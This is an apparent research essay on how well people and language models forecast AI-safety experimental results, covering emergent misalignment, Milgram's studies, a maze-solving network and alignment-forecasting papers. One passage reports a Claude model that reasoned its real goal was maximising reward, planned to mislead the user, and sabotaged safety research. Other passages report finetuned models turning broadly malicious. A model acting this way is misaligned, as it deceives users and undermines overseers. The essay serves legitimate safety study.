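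Mowshowitz commented that whether the result is good or bad news depends on what someone had already accounted for. Suppose the result favours the hypothesis that good traits are bound together, with a likelihood ratio of five to one. Someone who gave that hypothesis 50% should move to 83% and may feel much more hopeful. Someone who already gave it 95% should move only to 99%, so most of what they learn will concern something else, such as how easily training goes wrong. Both could have given the experimental result the same low probability beforehand, in which case a survey that measured only surprise would not have distinguished them.

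Experiments could test some of the disagreement. In a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, Zershaaneh Qureshi notes that his work also raises the possibility of "emergent alignment", in which training on narrow good behaviour leads to broader good behaviour. Yudkowsky's hopeful reading would become more plausible if this effect were as strong as emergent misalignment, whereas Turner's concern would look more serious if bad behaviour spread easily and good behaviour did not.

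Other parts of the disagreement concern systems that nobody can test yet. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the finding "a positive update, albeit a minor one". It gives two reasons to doubt that the finding will help much with a superintelligence. First, a model's concept of goodness may differ from real goodness in ways that matter once a powerful system pursues it. Second, a model can have a concept of goodness that doesn't control what it does.

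Organisers can record this kind of disagreement before anyone sees the result. For each possible outcome, they can ask respondents which hypothesis it would support and whether they would consider it good or bad news. Someone who later calls a result reassuring could then point to an answer recorded before the result was known.

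## What other recorded human forecasts have shown

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram collected some of the best-known forecasts of bad behaviour. He asked students and psychiatrists how many ordinary Americans would give a stranger severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and their answers were far too low. People have also written down what they expected of AI models before learning how the models behaved, but these forecasts are harder to score.

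### Milgram's obedience studies

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment in which 40 men from the New Haven area came to Yale for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man acted as a teacher and had to shock a learner in the next room for every wrong answer, going up by 15 volts each time. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. If a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter gave up to four prepared replies, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on". The learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The last switch was 450 volts, two steps beyond the group labelled "Danger: Severe Shock".

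Milgram described this set-up in detail to 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, and asked them to plot where 100 Americans of various occupations, aged 20 to 50, would stop. On average, they expected 1.2 of the 100 to continue to 450 volts, and the highest forecast was 3. Colleagues whom Milgram asked informally thought that few people, if any, would go past "Very Strong Shock", a range that ended at 240 volts. In the experiment, nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts.

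Chance cannot explain the gap, because with 40 participants the 95% Wilson interval for the true share runs from about 50% to 78%, far above 3%. The students studied the same subject at the same university and probably shared an assumption about how people respond to orders, so their close agreement was less reassuring than it would have looked before the experiment.

The psychiatrists' predictions were no better. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that they predicted most people would not go beyond 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be freed. They expected 4% to reach 300 volts and about one person in a thousand to reach 450, but 25 of 40 people reached 450.

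This figure differs from the 26 in the 1963 paper because the two surveys were about different versions of the experiment, both listed in *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014). In the version described to the psychiatrists, the teacher could hear the learner scream from the next room. Two groups of forecasters therefore made nearly the same mistake about slightly different experiments, which is stronger evidence than either survey alone.

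Milgram may have already known his result when he surveyed the psychiatrists, as the emergent misalignment team did when it ran its survey. Haslam and colleagues say that he numbered the versions of his experiment in the order he ran them. The screaming version is number 2, and the psychiatrists' survey is sometimes listed as number 21. If that number also reflects timing, he surveyed them after running the screaming version. The forecasts are still valid as long as the psychiatrists had not heard the result.

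The main weakness of both surveys is that each asked about only one version. Milgram ran 23, and obedience varied enormously between them. Haslam and colleagues combined the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants did so. These are some of the results:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
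| The learner screams from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves and can only be phoned | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The teacher chooses the voltage without direction | 1 of 40 |

A forecast of 1% to 3% would have been very accurate for the last version, in which participants chose the shock level themselves. Perhaps the students and psychiatrists imagined people deciding freely and gave too little weight to the experimenter's orders. Milgram could have tested this by asking the same people about both versions. If they had given 1% for each, they would have missed the effect of the orders. If they had expected a large difference but set both figures too low, they would have understood the experiment better than their forecasts suggested. A finetuning survey needs questions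 about its control experiments for the same reason.

There are also doubts about the obedience rates. Haslam and colleagues mention archival research that found "troubling discrepancies" between Milgram's public account of his methods and what he did in practice. This makes 65% a less certain benchmark for judging forecasters than the interval implies. Still, the true rate would have to be far below 65% for 1.2% to be a good forecast.

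### The maze network

In 2023, before publishing their findings about a small neural network, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer invited readers to predict its behaviour. The invitation, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, is an early example of AI safety researchers asking outsiders for numerical forecasts about a network pursuing the wrong goal.

Another team, Langosco and colleagues, had trained the network to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Nobody could tell from this training alone whether the network would go to cheese placed elsewhere, go to the top right anyway, or do something else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers did not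 intend.

Turner's team had finished its first round of experiments, and its members had privately recorded their own predictions along the way. To avoid giving the answers away, they promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to treat the invitation itself as evidence. In a later comment under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the write-up of the results, Turner added that some of the questions were there to hide what the team had found.

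About seven readers volunteered probabilities in the comments, one of whom had already talked to the team about the results. The organisers asked people to write their answers before reading anyone else's, but could not check whether they did.

#### Why most of the answers have no score

Turner's team looked at mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the top right. The mouse got the cheese 69.1% of the time in these mazes, so the network did not reliably follow either of the obvious routes.

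Several readers had expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was close. One said they would be surprised if it found more than 30% of the cheese placed in two particular quarters of the maze. Another gave a 75% chance that it would succeed less than a third of the time when the cheese was in the top left or bottom right of a very large maze. The 69.1% figure covers all maze sizes and cheese positions, so it doesn't show whether either forecast was right.

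The second reader asked for the missing figures after the results came out. Turner replied that the team had not answered every prediction question and did not have all the answers. But he gave a rough estimate for another of this reader's forecasts, about editing the network's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another). The reader had given a 75% chance that the team would find no way to send the mouse to "the top-left or bottom-right" of very large mazes at least a third of the time by editing fewer than 10% of the activations.

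Turner guessed that, by changing about 11 of 32,768 activations, the team could send the agent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. The reader was wrong if one corner is enough, but right if the edit had to work for both. Nobody had needed to choose between these criteria until one result fell above the threshold and the other below it.

Other questions depended on the team's opinion. One asked how likely it was that "we will conclude" that the network combined a cheese-seeking part with a part that sought the top right. Five readers gave between 60% and 85%. A sixth wrote "conclude what you want". The objection was fair, because Turner's team was judging a question that bore on its own theory. That theory, shard theory, predicts that a trained agent will have several goals that become active in different situations.

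Readers disagreed much more about how the network represented its goals. They had to divide 100% between a single objective, several goals that depend on the situation, and "something else weirder". One reader gave the single objective 80%, two gave it 10%, and another gave it 0.5% and put 99% on something weirder. The team concluded that there were several goals, more than the two it had expected. Three readers had given this option 60%, 20% and 15%, which correspond to surprisals of 0.7, 2.3 and 2.7 bits. These scores assume that the team's conclusion is correct, and a person who defines "goal" differently could reasonably choose another option.

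#### A surprise that went away

The clearest comparison comes from a longer list of questions about which distances affect the mouse's choice. One reader filled it in, giving the probability that a shorter distance makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese, with the other factors held constant. Turner's team first estimated these effects from 8,000 mazes, then checked them more thoroughly for *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*.

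| Distance | Reader's probability | First analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | 73% | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 70% | Yes | Weak evidence |
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest effect | Strong evidence |
| Decision square to top-right block, in a straight line | 40% | No, the opposite | Statistical artefact |

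The reader did well here, giving the strongest effect the highest probability. The team had used shard theory to predict the second effect in the table, and Turner had proposed testing it before the project began. If the network's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, straight-line distance should not affect its behavior, so this prediction was risky and deserves some credit. But the later evidence for this effect was weak.

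The team had expected the last effect to go the other way and wrote that it was confused by the result. It suspected an artefact, and the later analysis supported this. If someone had scored the forecasts after the first analysis, the team would have lost points for failing to predict an effect that was not there. A result that contradicts everyone's forecast may show that the forecasters misunderstood the system, but it is also a good reason to check the measurement.

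#### What the team did and did not write down

Although the team valued advance predictions highly, it has no forecast for one of its most striking findings, that changing a single activation could often redirect the mouse to a chosen place in the maze. Turner had a hunch that this would work, but by the team's own account he was too excited to record a prediction before trying it.

Turner did record a forecast about a related technique. The team had measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations and subtracted that difference, after which the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 81% to 3%. After seeing this work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that a similar method could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered the figure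 to 35% in early March 2023 and raised it to 65% five days later. In 2024, he called the idea his most successful prediction.

It is hard to say how much credit Turner deserves for his forecast of 60%, because he recalls that many colleagues were incredulous but gives no figures for them. If he was right, he gave the correct outcome only 1.2 times the probability that someone who said 50% did, but 12 times the probability that a colleague who said 5% would have.

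A reader of the original invitation asked whether the team had also recorded what it would expect if its assumptions were false, because someone who has only a wrong prediction can explain away the error and keep their preferred assumptions. The same reasoning supports asking about each hypothesis separately in a misalignment survey.

### Janus on weaker and stronger models

Janus made a more informal forecast about other models in February 2025, the week the emergent misalignment paper came out, without having read the paper. Mowshowitz quotes Janus as expecting a weaker model trained in a similar way to show "weaker/more shallow entanglement" between insecure code and other behaviour. Janus expected a stronger model of roughly the same type to show stronger effects, but less "on the level of" things with good or evil vibes.

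The first half fits the original team's results. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team had tried its datasets on weaker OpenAI models and on open models such as Qwen and Llama, which generally showed much less misalignment after training on insecure code. But these results already existed when Janus wrote, and the paper's abstract named the models with the strongest effect. The first half counts as a forecast only if Janus had not already learned this from the discussion around the paper.

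GPT-4.1 is a better test because OpenAI released it later. Evans recalls that it gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o, which agrees with Janus. But this is one comparison between two models, which may differ in more than strength.

Evans said, however, that later work found emergent misalignment in weaker models trained on other datasets of narrow bad behaviour. He suspects that insecure code has less effect on weak models partly because they do not understand what is wrong with it. To see the harm, a model has to recognise the vulnerability and also grasp that the user did not ask for it and may not notice. If that is the reason, stronger models should show more misalignment only until they understand the examples well, after which further gains in strength might make little difference.

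At the time, Mowshowitz agreed with Janus about models slightly stronger than GPT-4o, but expected the effect to peak at some point. He thought models past that point would become more deliberate and might learn that the training was only about malicious code. The two forecasts agree on GPT-4.1 and differ only for models above some level of ability, which neither specified. A fair test would be to train several sizes of model from one family on the same data, including a dataset that even the smallest model can recognise as harmful.

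The second half of Janus's expectation is vaguer. Evans told 80,000 Hours about a Claude model that Anthropic trained in coding environments where it could cheat. The model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then planned to tell the user something more acceptable. It also tried to sabotage safety research when researchers used it on a real codebase. This behaviour is less like a cartoon villain's than writing a guest list of Nazis, which is roughly what Janus expected. But Anthropic also used a different kind of training, so the change may have nothing to do with the model's strength. And OpenAI's reasoning models, which came after GPT-4o, sometimes wrote that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", which is very close to an evil vibe.

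The forecast's main weakness is that Janus gave no probabilities, no date and no way to measure strength or depth. Almost any later results would have contained something that agreed with it. A version that others could score might have given an 80% chance that OpenAI's next general-purpose model would have a higher misalignment rate than GPT-4o on the same eight questions, after the same training.

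### Did people expect too much misbehaviour or too little?

Milgram's students and psychiatrists expected far too little obedience. The respondents to the emergent misalignment survey seem to have erred in the same direction, although nobody can say by how much. Janus got the direction right for the models tested so far. Some of the maze readers doubted that the mouse would find distant cheese, and the overall figure of 69.1% may mean that they expected too much misgeneralisation, but the team did not publish the breakdown needed to check.

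These forecasts don't show that people generally underestimate misbehaviour, partly because forecasters who expect almost none can't overestimate it by much. The students' average of 1.2% could have been too high by at most 1.2 percentage points, but too low by nearly 99. The same limit applies to a question about whether GPT-4o will praise Hitler after a coding exercise. To find out whether researchers also overestimate misbehaviour, organisers have to include experiments where most researchers predict a lot of it.

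These cases are also a selected sample, because they became famous for their surprising results. Haslam and colleagues attribute the lasting interest in Milgram's work to the shock of finding that most ordinary people obeyed. If Milgram had surveyed psychiatrists only about the version in which teachers chose the voltage themselves, they might have said one in a thousand, he would have found one in forty, and hardly anyone would cite the survey. A forecast that a model would misbehave, followed by an experiment in which it did not, is even easier to forget. In the economists' 100 projects, where the selection was less severe, forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the studies found.

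Recollections cannot replace recorded forecasts. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, for internal safety testing. He said these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies, which the people using them had not intended and did not realise were there. His account does not establish another case of experts expecting too little misalignment, because failing to notice a problem is different from predicting that it will not occur, and Evans was describing other people's expectations after the result was known. If a colleague had asked before the tests, someone at Anthropic might have given a 30% chance of such a side effect.

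## Using language models to test what was predictable

Nearly every AI safety researcher now knows how the insecure-code experiment came out, so it is too late to ask them what they would have expected. Organisers can instead ask for a forecast from a language model whose training cut-off, the date of the latest text it was trained on, is earlier than the result's publication. They can also ask the model the same question hundreds of times in different wordings, which no human respondent would tolerate. If the model forecasts well, its answers suggest what someone could have worked out from the text available at the time, though researchers may have expected something quite different.

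### An 85% forecast for base models

In the week the emergent misalignment paper came out, Mowshowitz listed further experiments worth running. One was to repeat the finetuning on a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, to test Colin Fraser's suggestion that the finetuning was reversing GPT-4o's earlier training. Mowshowitz discussed the work with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and reported that its most interesting prediction was an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model.

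*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives Claude 3.7's cut-off as 1 November 2024, so the paper Claude was asked about should not have been in its training data. But Claude must have learned the main result from the conversation, because it was forecasting whether "this" would also work elsewhere. Its 85% forecast is therefore not evidence that the main result was predictable.

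Later that spring, Evans said in a talk that base models showed the effect too. If that counts as a yes, the forecast has a surprisal of 0.23 bits and a Brier score of 0.0225, compared with 2.7 bits and 0.72 if it counts as a no. The scores for a yes are very good, but they come from one forecast that Mowshowitz picked out as the most interesting. He did not publish the prompt or a rule for what would count as working.

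A rule would have helped, because the team could not test base models in the usual way. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model from Alibaba, answered every question with code after finetuning, even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The team therefore put each question inside a request to complete a small web application written in Python.

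The model often gave harmless-looking answers that contained insecure code, such as a list of good deeds with a command to delete files in the middle. The team did not want to count these as misaligned, since the model had been trained to write such code. It raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something worse than insecure code. Some were still hard to classify, such as a script that displays the message "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a misaligned answer. The team advises caution about the absolute numbers.

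The result also depended on how the team labelled the two speakers. With the labels "User" and "Assistant", Betley and colleagues found 58.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 2.6% after training on secure code. With "User_1" and "User_2", the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. If Mowshowitz had asked whether the gap would be at least 5 percentage points, the answer would have been yes with the first pair of labels (55.6 points) and no with the second (4.0 points). Few people would think to specify the labels in such a question. The word "Assistant" may matter because base models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, which could supply some of what assistant training normally adds.

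### Experts and models on ordinary experiments

One forecast cannot show whether models are good at predicting experiments. Wen and colleagues built a test of 1,585 questions from conference papers. Each question describes two research ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off of 1 June 2024.

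An answer counted only if the model chose the same idea when the two ideas were shown in reverse order. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with access to summaries of earlier papers. After finetuning on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, it was right 77% of the time. The older GPT-3.5-turbo, whose knowledge cut-off is September 2021, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training.

The team also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and asked them about 45 of the pairs. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each answer. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 pairs in total (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the finetuned system. The difference is only seven pairs, though Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. The 95% Wilson intervals are 35% to 63% for the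 experts and 50% to 77% for the system. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the scores were known, raises the experts' total to 27 pairs, two fewer than the system's.

Even with this uncertainty, the experts' near-chance result fits the finding from economics that working in a field does not make people better at forecasting its results. The finetuned system's result on the full test suggests that earlier papers contain information about later results that researchers may not be using. However, choosing the better of two methods is a much narrower task than foreseeing an effect nobody has thought of.

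The system could also have scored well by using shortcuts or leaked results. To limit leaks, Wen and colleagues let it retrieve only papers from before June 2024. To test for shortcuts, they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. They also checked 289 possible shortcuts proposed by a language model, such as favouring the more mathematical idea. For 255 of these, the system was at least 62% accurate on pairs where the shortcut would have given the wrong answer.

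The test best protected against leaks used 33 pairs from projects that had never been public. The system got 21 of these right (63.6%), with an interval from 47% to 78%. The lower score may be due to chance, to the different subject (all the projects were about new ways of prompting models), or to a leak into the main test.

The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports a larger lead for models in neuroscience, with 81.4% accuracy against 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Wen and colleagues describe the task as choosing between a real abstract and a copy with altered results. They consider it easy because even a small finetuned model scores above 80%. A model might recognise the altered abstract from an awkward sentence without being able to predict the experiment's result.

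Other researchers have since trained models to compare research ideas. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* uses 11,488 pairs of ideas with results from Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark scores. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheap finetuned models match or beat frontier models. The paper covers only language processing and may inherit errors from the leaderboards. These results support Wen and colleagues' finding that training on past outcomes greatly improves forecasts.

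### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

At the end of his talk, Evans asked whether researchers could predict behaviours like emergent misalignment in advance instead of discovering them by accident. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Alignment Forecasting* by reading the training data. Each question specifies a model, a finetuning dataset of 1,000 examples and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that the finetuning will make that misbehaviour clearly more common.

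To find the answers, the team finetuned 17 models on datasets from a set of 32. Some datasets were harmless, some contained one kind of bad behaviour in one field, such as sycophantic business advice, and some mixed bad examples into ordinary training data. The team then tested for 16 types of misbehaviour, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each. Each question had four options, one of them misaligned, and the team sampled 20 answers to each question.

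An increase counts only if it is statistically reliable across the 200 questions and larger than the same model's usual drift after training on harmless data. The second condition is necessary because a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically reliable but too small to matter in practice.

The team reserved the five most capable models and nine datasets for testing, so both the model and the data in every test were new to the forecaster. The team ran 27 of the 45 possible combinations of model and dataset. Of these, 21 had usable results for all 16 types of misbehaviour and six had usable results for 15, giving 21 × 16 + 6 × 15 = 426 test cases. Misbehaviour increased in 95 of them, or 22%.

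#### How the forecaster works

The forecaster combines four numbers, all available before anyone finetunes the target model on the new dataset:

- *F*, how often this type of misbehaviour increased in the training cases.
- *D*, how strongly the dataset pushes towards this misbehaviour. GPT-5 reads a sample of the data and writes a short report, and then Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report and some of the raw examples to give a score from 0 to 100.
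- *M*, the dataset's highest such score for any of the 16 types, which measures its general push towards misbehaviour.
- *T*, how often the target model chose the misaligned options before finetuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability *p*. With each number expressed in standard deviations from its average in the training cases, the formula is:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −1.97 + 0.96*F* − 0.50*D* + 2.40*M* − 0.19*T*

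If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if *D* and *M* are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if *F* is as well. *D* and *M* are almost the same in most cases, with a correlation of 0.97, and leaving *D* out barely changes the forecasts, so the minus sign before *D* does not mean that pushing a model towards deception makes deception less likely.

#### How well it does

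Chen and colleagues report Brier scores and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour increased got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All four numbers, combined by regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
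| Only *F* and *T*, without reading the dataset | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Inkling, an open model, finetuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without that finetuning | 0.553 | 0.190 |

Forecasting 24.6% for every case, the share of training cases in which misbehaviour increased, would give a Brier score of 0.174. The regression improves on this by about 23%, a useful but modest gain. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks the cases nearly as well as the regression, but its probabilities are so inaccurate that its Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's.

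The team also asked 17 frontier models directly, without giving them the four numbers. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of only 0.653. The target models did worse than chance, at 0.448, when asked to forecast their own behaviour. Three frontier models that had scored between 0.57 and 0.64 scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when they could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. Evidence from similar experiments therefore seems to help more than reasoning from a description.

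The comparison does not include human forecasters, so it is unclear whether researchers who read the same datasets would do better or worse than the regression. A panel answering even 50 of the 426 questions would give a first indication.

#### Where it falls short

The forecaster mainly estimates how dangerous a dataset is and uses little information about the target model. The team calls it "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator". It could identify insecure code as risky data but would be much less useful for predicting that GPT-4o would react more strongly than a weaker model.

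The 426 cases also provide less evidence than 426 independent cases would, because they come from 27 finetuned models, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of one collection of conversations. When the team repeated the analysis with 200 random splits of models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in conversation. The team used the forecaster to find and remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, finetuned GPT-4.1 on the rest, and had another AI hold long conversations with it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating for concerning behaviour was 2.91 with this filtering and 2.95 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the multiple-choice questions, removing the same number of examples at random reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment more than removing the suspicious ones.

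The forecaster also benefits from knowledge that nobody had in 2024. The team included *M* because research on emergent misalignment had found that bad training data can change a model's whole character. The study is evidence that people can now partly predict such effects, but it can't show that they could have predicted the first of them.

### Would later explanations have allowed the forecast?

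*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* makes the stronger claim that the effect is predictable from the model before finetuning. Its team ran training and test prompts through the original model, recorded the activations in its middle layers, and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. Another model then rated how evil the finetuned model's answers to the test prompts were. Test prompts closer to the training average tended to get more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

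A researcher who had known about this pattern in January 2025 could have forecast which questions the finetuning would affect most, but probably not that it would make the model malicious. The main analysis measures distance using only the prompts, which were nearly the same in the insecure-code data and the secure-code control. The distances would therefore have been almost identical for both datasets, even though only the insecure code made the model misaligned. The 822 test prompts also came from a search for questions that a model could answer in an evil way, and the researcher would have had no particular reason to look for evil answers then.

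Another finding would have made emergent misalignment from insecure code seem less likely. The team rewrote the same content as advice and as code, and the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. A researcher who knew this would have expected code to have relatively little effect on how a model talks about unrelated topics such as dinner parties.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations on test prompts before finetuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. The two studies make it more plausible that some of the pattern could have been predicted. But both teams already knew about emergent misalignment when they chose what to measure, and with enough possible measures, one is likely to fit known results.

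A better test is to fix the measure and then forecast something new. *Not Magical* does this on a small scale. It fits a direction in the model's activations to one set of prompts, then uses that direction to predict how rewording the prompts or adding random text changes misalignment. The predictions were reasonably accurate. A harder test would be to forecast, before training, which of ten untried datasets will cause broad misalignment.

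### Asking an older model about the original experiment

None of these studies asks the original question of a model whose training data predates the discovery of emergent misalignment. Organisers could take a model with a training cut-off in 2024, describe the insecure-code and secure-code datasets, and ask for the probability of a given gap in misaligned answers between models trained on each. They could then ask again after giving it the April 2024 paper on refusal, which one of the Nature referees thought made the result unsurprising. If the forecast rose from 5% to 40% with that paper, but stayed at 5% with an unrelated paper of the same length, the referee's argument would look stronger.

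The test works only if the model does not know the result, and its official training cut-off does not guarantee this. Developers may use newer text when they train it as an assistant, and a model with web search can look up the paper. A model trained on text from the months just before the paper came out might also have seen a draft or a rumour about the result. Organisers can turn off search and ask the model what it knows about later events, but a model may be influenced by text it cannot recall on request.

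Older models are less likely to have been trained on the results, but they tend to forecast worse. GPT-3.5-turbo still scored close to chance in Wen and colleagues' test after finetuning, so a low forecast from such a model would not show that emergent misalignment was unpredictable. Organisers should first test the older model on other finetuning experiments published after its cut-off. If it cannot predict which of those caused misbehaviour, they should not draw conclusions from its forecast about insecure code.

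Leading questions can bias models as well as people. Chen and colleagues give their prompted forecasters a definition of the misbehaviour and ten sample questions with the misaligned option marked. This is reasonable for checking a dataset for known problems, but in a test of whether the original result was predictable, it would give away the part that surprised people. Organisers could first ask what else might change after the finetuning, count how often broad malice appears in several hundred answers, and only then name it and ask for a probability.

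A model's forecast does not show what researchers believed at the time. If an older model gave emergent misalignment a 60% chance, the people in the team's survey would still have found it surprising, and a forecast of 2% could not fill in the survey's missing figures. Prompting the model to answer as a typical safety researcher from 2024 only produces an estimate of what those researchers believed. A report should therefore keep model forecasts separate from human answers, and give the exact prompt, the model's version and training cut-off, and the date of the test.
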